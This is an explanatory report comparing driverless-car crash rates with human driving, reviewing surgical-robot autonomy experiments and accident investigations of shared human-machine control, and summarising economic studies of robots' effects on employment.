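Insurance claims provide another measure that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety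 features, so newer vehicles explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

### The average driver and the empty car

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating how driverless cars would change road safety overall, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person or the taxi drivers they replace. Waymo says no public data exist for calculating a comparable rate for taxi drivers.

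Time of day may also matter, because people crash more often late at night. The available mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the hours when its cars are busiest. Waymo's results also don't apply to places with heavy snow, because none of the cities gets much.

A driverless taxi can also travel with nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo responds that its rate of airbag deployments is also 82% below the benchmark, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The low deployment rate is good evidence that the cars avoid crashes.

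For someone choosing between driving and taking a driverless taxi, the taxi's empty miles still matter. If the taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, it has about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger miles instead of 0.67. That is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%, assuming the person would otherwise have driven straight to their destination. Total injury crashes would rise only if Waymo's cars drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

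### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

If a service causes r deaths per mile and the deaths are independent, the probability of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/N. A service would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than a human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which is near the middle of the recent range. At a human rate of 1.1, it would need about 270 million miles.

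A few deaths make the requirement much harder to meet, even if other drivers caused them.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 377 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 500 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 615 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be just enough to show that its cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers if nobody had died. But Waymo groups fatal crashes with those causing serious injury, and there were about three in total. If three crashes had each killed one person, the observed rate would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but the upper bound on the true rate would be about 2.9, more than twice the human rate.

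The national death rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo pools results from successive versions of its software. It drove roughly 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026, so even a perfect record would mostly reflect recent versions, and a future version could be better or worse. The difference between 3 and 58 crashes with a death or serious injury is far stronger evidence than the data can yet provide about deaths alone. Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not obtained a police report, so the count of 3 could rise slightly.

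### Supervised driving in Teslas

Tesla sells a level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and navigates. O'Kane (2025) reports in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* that Tesla claims North American owners using FSD drive about 5 million miles per major collision. To compare this with human driving, Tesla uses government estimates of how many miles Americans drive and how many vehicles crash.

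This baseline covers all the country's cars, including old ones without automatic braking. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and may turn it off in the conditions where crashes are most likely. Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the car and its driver together, since the record of supervised driving improves whenever a driver brakes in time to prevent a crash. A good record therefore can't show how safe the car would be without the driver, or how much safer the driver is with FSD.

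IIHS warns that supervising a level 2 system is monotonous enough to wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. This is consistent with the takeover experiments, but the warning doesn't include a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) uses NHTSA data to count crashes in which an airbag deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use. There were 950 from January to September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. The newsletter argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. The share of FSD miles driven in cities also rose, from 36% to 42%, and city driving is more complex than highway driving.

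Tesla accounts for most level 2 crash reports, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which the reports listed FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot as engaged. The public versions of the federal records are redacted, however, so outsiders have trouble learning more than the number of crashes. These figures don't show whether supervised driving is safer or more dangerous than driving unaided.

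### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its taxis on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counted 24 crashes involving the driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles from then until the end of September, or about 12 per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study is much lower, at 4.06 per million miles, but it includes only crashes reported to the police.

Tesla's rate would equal the human rate if about a third of its crashes were serious enough for a police report. It would be about 2.6, below the human rate, if the share were 22%, as in the IIHS sample, and three times the human rate if the share were 100%. The true share is probably above 22%, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report many of the smallest incidents. Tesla's taxis also drive partly in cities that the IIHS study did not cover, such as Dallas. Its driverless cars have not yet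 driven enough miles to show whether they are safer than human drivers.

An earlier comparison by Fortune (2026) concluded that Tesla's taxis crashed eight times as often as human drivers, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, mostly with safety monitors still on board. It assumed that an average American crashes once every 500,000 miles. That is close to the number of crashes per mile on US roads, but a typical crash involves two vehicles, so the rate per driver is higher. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At the second rate, human drivers would have had 2.6 crashes over Tesla's distance, which makes Tesla's rate about five times as high. This comparison still includes minor bumps for Tesla but only police-reported crashes for human drivers.

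News reports often give only the number of crashes. Enrico (2026) explains in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's count in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its rate per mile fell. Loynds (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, which Tesla designed as a driverless taxi, crashed eight times in its first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of these crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

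The categories in the reports can also mislead. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a report that NHTSA's data list as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The taxi had driven over a pothole at 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

Tesla's own description is no more informative. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* quotes the company's head of AI software as saying that any reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. "Notable" has no standard definition, and 380,000 miles is too short to reveal much about serious crashes. At the human benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, an average driver would have about 0.08 crashes with a death or serious injury over that distance.

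Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis exceed speed limits in school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 cars and is based partly on three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries connected with the petition, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant it.

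### What remote staff can do

A driverless taxi still depends on people. When one of Waymo's cars meets an uncommon situation, it can contact a remote assistant for information about its surroundings. If traffic cones block part of a lane, for example, the assistant can look at the camera images and tell the car that the lane is closed, but the car steers itself around the cones. Waymo says an independent auditor found its remote assistance in line with the industry's best practices.

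The SAE standard distinguishes this kind of advice from remote driving, a form of teleoperation in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates. An assistant who only gives advice has much less control than a remote driver and usually can't prevent a sudden crash. If a child runs into the road, there is no time to ask for help. The car may not request help at all if it fails to recognise that a situation is unusual.

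Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla taxi, three of them since Tesla started removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two of the reports only the written description mentions the remote driver. The newsletter found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. Their staff may still drive remotely at times, since a trip without a crash produces no report. The reports also don't show how often a remote assistant's bad advice contributes to a crash.

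Waymo's crash rate covers a service that includes remote assistants, and Tesla's includes some human driving. Neither rate measures how safe the cars would be if nobody answered their requests for help. Waymo believes remote assistance has helped it expand safely.

Each company still decides where its taxis operate, within the limits of its permits. In California, Waymo and Zoox have permits to offer paid driverless rides, but Tesla doesn't.

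### Levels of autonomy in surgery

Most surgical robots leave far more control to a person than a driverless taxi does. With the best-known, the da Vinci, a surgeon directs the instruments from a console. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to the manufacturer's figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

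A scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 has six levels:

- At level 0, the robot only follows the surgeon's movements.
- At level 1, it guides or steadies those movements while the surgeon stays in continuous control.
- At level 2, it performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches.
- At level 3, it proposes ways to perform a task, and the surgeon selects or approves one.
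- At level 4, it makes decisions about the operation while a surgeon supervises.
- At level 5, it performs the whole operation without a surgeon.

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, meaning they have no autonomy. Millions of operations have therefore produced almost no evidence about how safely a robot would operate by itself. A complication after da Vinci surgery may result from the surgeon's decision, the machine or the illness, but not from a robot's decision about where to cut. Surgery has no record like Waymo's, so researchers have to rely on small experiments.

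### Eight pig gallbladders

In one of the most advanced experiments, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a da Vinci robot on pig gallbladders outside the body, with no surgeon at the console. The robot's task was to clip and cut the two tubes that attach the gallbladder, which is an important part of removing it but not the whole operation.

Two neural networks controlled the robot. Every three seconds, the first received the latest camera images and produced an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. The second turned the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the first network detected a mistake, it issued a correction instead, such as to move the right arm further to the right.

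The team trained the system on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 gallbladders. According to the *SRT-H* project page (2025), the operators sometimes made a mistake on purpose, such as missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. Errors accumulate in a long procedure, so a robot that completed each of the task's 17 steps 99% of the time and could not recover would finish only 84% of its attempts.

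In the test, the robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It corrected mistakes without help, including missing a grasp, overshooting with a clip and aiming the clip at both tubes instead of one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the first network chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot probably succeeded anyway because it got a new instruction every three seconds and could try again. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, which is normally a nurse's job.

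Eight successes in eight attempts is a small sample. A robot that fails 31% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. The test also left out much of what makes surgery difficult, because a gallbladder on a bench does not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

The researchers compared the robot with one expert surgeon. They altered the tools so that they neither clipped nor cut, and both could work on the same tissue. The robot moved more smoothly and over shorter distances than the surgeon but took about 41% longer. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Science Friday that his team had run the robot slowly so that they could intervene, and that they had not made a thorough comparison with surgeons. The result shows that the robot could do the steps, but not whether it could do them as safely as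 a surgeon.

### Live animals in 2026

At the University of California San Diego, surgeons used two humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* reports that the surgeons directed every movement from a console. Despite their human appearance, the robots had no more autonomy than a da Vinci surgical robot.

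A robot can collaborate with a surgeon while replacing the assistant who would have held the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a system controlled the surgeon's camera view throughout complete operations in living subjects. Compared with a human assistant, it gave a consistently better view and was associated with a lower workload.

Yee and colleagues trained a neural network to control two robot arms holding surgical instruments. For training data, they put sensors on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held tools and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four live rabbits. They then tried the system on four other rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, and could take back control at any time.

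The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In each of the three, it grasped the appendix and cut it with an electric current. This took 15 to 34 seconds, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth rabbit, a safety function stopped one arm at the handover because the arm was in a poor starting position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Because there were only four attempts, the robot's true success rate could be as low as about 25%.

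The surgeon made only a few decisions during the operation, but the robot needed them. The team had intended the system to recognise the phase from the camera images, without the surgeon's keypress, but its estimate matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the system's estimate cut the share of runs that reached the final stage from 81% to 25%.

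Yee and colleagues also found that imitating surgeons more accurately did not make the robot safer. As they allowed more of the network to adapt to the recordings, its errors in predicting a surgeon's movements shrank, but the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained an instrument dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A hospital would therefore have to judge such a robot by the results of many operations, not by how closely its movements resemble a surgeon's. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes a certain serious complication in fewer than one operation in 1,000, surgeons would have to supervise about 3,000 operations without seeing it once.

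## Accident investigations of divided control

Crash rates show how often a system fails, but not why neither the person nor the machine prevented a particular accident. Investigators can sometimes find out because cars and aircraft record what the software did and how people responded, often to a fraction of a second. Control was divided in different ways in the five cases below, and in each case the person who might have helped failed to do so for a different reason.

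### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was steering, braking and accelerating. The operator in the driver's seat could take over by touching the wheel or the pedals, and Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the pedals. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, so Uber decided where and how to do it.

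The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

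| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
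| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no alert to do so. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car slowed gently and relied on the operator.

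The delay probably mattered less than it seems, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Without the delay, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. If it had immediately braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 18. The failure to predict her path was more serious. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

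The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

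The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

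The operator had a clear view and a working brake, so she was physically able to supervise the car. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge had warned people do badly, on a route she had completed 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from each car, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

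### Air France 447

The autopilot and automatic throttle were flying Air France 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 while two co-pilots supervised. The captain had left to rest about ten minutes earlier. He had implied that the less experienced co-pilot was in charge but never said so in front of both men. The flight-control software normally prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft, or raising the nose so far that the wings lose much of their lift.

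At 2:10:05, after ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected. The software's stall protection ended at almost the same moment. The pilots therefore had to fly by hand without a safeguard they were used to, at night, in turbulence, and near the highest altitude the aircraft could sustain.

The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. One message showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Both pilots soon realised that they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that problem. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his control stick.

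The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 while losing speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The other co-pilot briefly took control, but the first took it back without saying anything. When the captain returned, just over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

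The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The recordings end less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), investigators blamed small technical problems that the crew had not been thoroughly trained to correct, together with poor communication between the pilots. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. They had legal authority over the aircraft and working controls, but they did not understand its condition when control returned to them from the automation.

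In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", reversing their 2023 acquittal. Both companies said they would appeal. The ruling is the opposite of what Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict, although it came 17 years after the crash. It is compatible with the finding that the pilots made mistakes, because a court decides who is legally responsible, while investigators look for anything that might prevent another accident.

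### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, were flying by hand when software called MCAS began pushing the nose down against their inputs. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but it would start again a few seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had chosen this division of control, and the US aviation regulator had certified the aircraft.

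MCAS used only one sensor at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated this aircraft's sensor. The software therefore acted on a false reading. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, and Karmini and Mason (2019), in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, write that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if it malfunctioned.

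After take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Near the end, the first officer was pulling back on the control column with 103 pounds (47 kg) of force. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

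Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their conclusion: Boeing set off the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors, which included problems with maintenance and training. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault immediately and correct it without exceptional skill or strength. It treated the override as easy because each correction was easy, and did not allow for a crew that had to keep repeating the correction while dealing with several other warnings caused by the same bad sensor.

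A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false reading set off MCAS. By then pilots knew about the system, and this crew cut the power to the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. This is stronger evidence that the override was hard to use, because the crew found the right switches and still could not recover.

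Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once for each event, and never to push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. The last change restored the pilots' authority over the aircraft's motion, which better training alone could not have done.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Software controlled each car's motion and its response to a collision. Remote staff could assist, and the company decided where to operate, within the limits of its California permits.

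On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi also hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors. The software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own location. It classified the impact as a side collision, after which it makes sense for a car to move out of traffic. Several sensors had picked up signs of a person under the car, but the software did not recognise them.

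The car began to pull over almost immediately, before remote staff had time to assess the situation. There are signs that the staff knew about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw. Whatever they understood, the procedure did not require the car to wait for them. A car that stayed still after every collision until a person had checked its cameras would not have dragged her, though it would sometimes block traffic after a minor bump.

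The company's investigation is less independent than the NTSB's. The law firm Quinn Emanuel led it, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. He also notes that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention those at General Motors.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. The department had the authority to take the cars off the road but depended on Cruise for the information it needed to do so.

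### A wrong answer about a school bus

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty, driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. Texas law required the car to remain stopped. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and waited for the answer. An agent in Michigan incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

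The car controlled its own motion, but the agent's answer determined whether it stayed. As in the off-switch game, asking a person improves the result only if that person judges well enough. Here the car was already doing the right thing, and the agent's answer made the outcome worse. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered no or what the camera images showed.

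Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, so having a driver in the car didn't guarantee a stop either. But Waymo's problem went beyond one bad answer. Austin's school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and in December 2025 Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator uses such queries to check whether a recall was adequate.

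### Accidents that never reach an investigator

No single remedy would have worked in all these cases. A camera that detected when the operator looked away could have helped in Tempe, and Uber later installed one. It would not have helped the Lion Air pilots, who were fully engaged, or the woman under the Cruise taxi. More time would not necessarily have helped either, since the Lion Air crew had several minutes and the agent in Michigan was answering a question about a car that had already stopped.

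Case reports can establish that a failure is possible and how it unfolds, but not how common it is. Suppose software makes 1,000 dangerous errors and its supervisors correct 990 of them. Investigators examine the ten resulting crashes and find that in each one a person failed to intervene. If the supervisors had corrected only 500 errors, investigators would find the same thing in each of the 500 crashes, so the reports would look alike whether supervision worked 99% of the time or half the time.

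The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut the power to the tail motor, continued by hand and landed safely. Their success is on record mainly because the next flight crashed. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* confirms that the aircraft had known problems before the accident. But the earlier crew's written report did not mention the switches they had used, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

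Machines also prevent accidents, but investigations don't cover those. The stall protection that Air France 447 lost may have kept pilots on other flights from stalling, and an uneventful flight doesn't lead to a public report.

Looking only at accidents can also make ordinary behaviour seem decisive. French investigators studied earlier flights that lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. None of those crews appears to have used the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant, yet their flights did not end in disaster. The Air France crew's failure to use the manoeuvre therefore can't explain the crash by itself, and the sustained climb is a better explanation.

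Uber's own records had a similar gap. They list 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In one, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the operator had avoided both vehicles, the incident would not have been on the list. To estimate how well operators supervised, Uber would have needed to count their successful interventions and check how often they watched the road when nothing went wrong. The cameras in its cars could have supplied much of that information.

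## Effects of robots on jobs and the quality of work

Robots affect far more people through their jobs than through accidents. They change whether people have a job, what it pays and what they do all day. Economists measure these effects by comparing places, firms or workers with many robots to similar ones with few.

### How the same robot can raise or lower employment

Much of this research uses a model in which production consists of tasks that either people or robots can do. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) describe three effects of a new robot on an industry's employment. First, the robot takes over tasks that people used to do. Second, it makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do, including in other industries. Third, the automated industry grows at the expense of others because its products cost less. In *Automation and New Tasks*,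 Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) add that technology can create new tasks that people do better than machines.

Suppose 100 people make 1,000 tables a week, and labour is the only cost, at $100 per table. Robots then take over a fifth of the work at half the cost. Each table now needs $80 of labour and $10 of robot time, so the factory can cut its price by 10%. The number of workers it needs is

workers = 100 × 0.8 × (new output / old output)

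| Rise in sales after the price cut | Tables per week | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,050 | 84 |
| 25% | 1,250 | 100 |
| 40% | 1,400 | 112 |

Sales have to rise by 25% to save every job. If they rise by only 5%, new tasks could still make up the difference. For example, the factory might start making tables to order and hire 20 people to advise customers and draw up designs, which would bring employment to 104.

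A mediocre robot is worse for workers than an excellent one. If the robots cost 95% as much as the people they replace, they displace the same 20 workers, but the price falls by only 1%, to $99, and sales hardly change. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, firms adopt a robot even if it is only slightly cheaper than people, but the boost to demand depends on how much cheaper it is.

New tasks may also arrive too slowly. Using data on US industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower employment growth to fewer new tasks, slower productivity growth and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing.

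### Job losses in US local labour markets

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Robot counts were available by country and industry but not by town, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If a tenth of an area's workers are in an industry that adds 50 robots per thousand workers, that industry contributes 5 robots per thousand to the area's exposure.

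Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of robots on US jobs using how quickly the same industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the US. They did this because a US industry might buy robots in response to a domestic change that also affects jobs directly, such as worsening labour relations. The method would fail if a shock hit the same industries on both continents, but they found that competition from Chinese imports and other major trends did not explain the results.

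US industry added about one robot per thousand workers in this period. An increase of that size reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no exposure. The wage loss is about $385 a year for someone earning $50,000, and the employment loss is roughly six jobs per robot. Some of the jobs lost were in shops, construction and personal services, because people who lose their jobs or earn less spend less locally.

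The national job loss per robot is smaller than the local loss because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the robot owners' profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot eliminates 3.3 jobs nationally, and that each additional robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42%. These national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between areas.

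The local result is fairly strong evidence that robots reduced employment. The most exposed areas were not already declining between 1970 and 1990, and the losses extended beyond car manufacturing, which had 38% of the robots. Other kinds of machinery and software had no similar negative effect. But the data end in 2007, and robot use in US workplaces more than doubled between 2009 and 2017, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. The study covers robots that work without a human operator, so it measures substitution more than collaboration.

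### Germany's losses in factories and gains in services

The same method gives a different result in Germany. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records to compare 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. The average area's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers, much more than in the US. More exposed areas lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services, particularly in firms that serve other businesses. In earlier preliminary results, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting to Robots*, estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot.

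In the comparison with the most controls, one more robot per thousand workers changed total employment by 0.07%, with a 95% range from about −0.3% to +0.4%. A loss of six jobs per robot, as in US commuting zones, would be −0.6%. That is well outside the range, so the result is evidence against a loss that large, not just a failure to detect one.

Most existing factory workers kept their jobs. Many moved to new tasks at the same plant, and the new jobs tended to pay more and involve less routine work. But manufacturers hired fewer young people, who went into services or stayed in education longer. Layoff counts don't include people who were never hired, so a company can truthfully say it dismissed nobody even though its robots reduced the number of jobs.

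Average earnings hardly changed for the workers the researchers followed over time, but individual workers fared very differently. People who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to change employers or leave manufacturing lost a significant part of their earnings and did not easily recover it. Managers and technical scientists benefited, while machine operators did worse. The differences arose mainly between workers who had started in similar positions.

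Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated in areas with weaker unions, which suggests that labour protections affect which workers are displaced. Comparing Germany with the US can't establish this, because the two countries also differ in their industries, exports and training. But the comparison does show that robots can replace many factory workers without reducing total employment.

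### Why a firm can gain workers while its region loses them

Studies of individual firms often find that firms with robots hire more people. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25% within four years and their employment by about 10% on average. Each unit of output therefore took roughly a tenth less labour, but sales grew enough that total employment still rose. Labour's share of costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

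Firms without robots, meanwhile, lost a substantial number of jobs. Suppose two furniture factories each employ 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 75. The factory with robots now employs 35 more people than the other, which could be mistaken for 35 jobs created by robots. But the two factories together employ 15 fewer people than before, and that is the relevant figure for a government worried about unemployment.

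In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, only 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. Employment grew at the firms that adopted robots, but their competitors lost more jobs than these firms added, so overall employment in their industries fell. Firms that adopt robots tend to be larger and more productive beforehand, so some of them would probably have grown anyway.

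Regional studies include competitors in the same region and local shops and suppliers, but miss benefits and losses elsewhere. International comparisons can capture some of these. Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and had no significant effect on total employment, but reduced employment among low-skilled workers.

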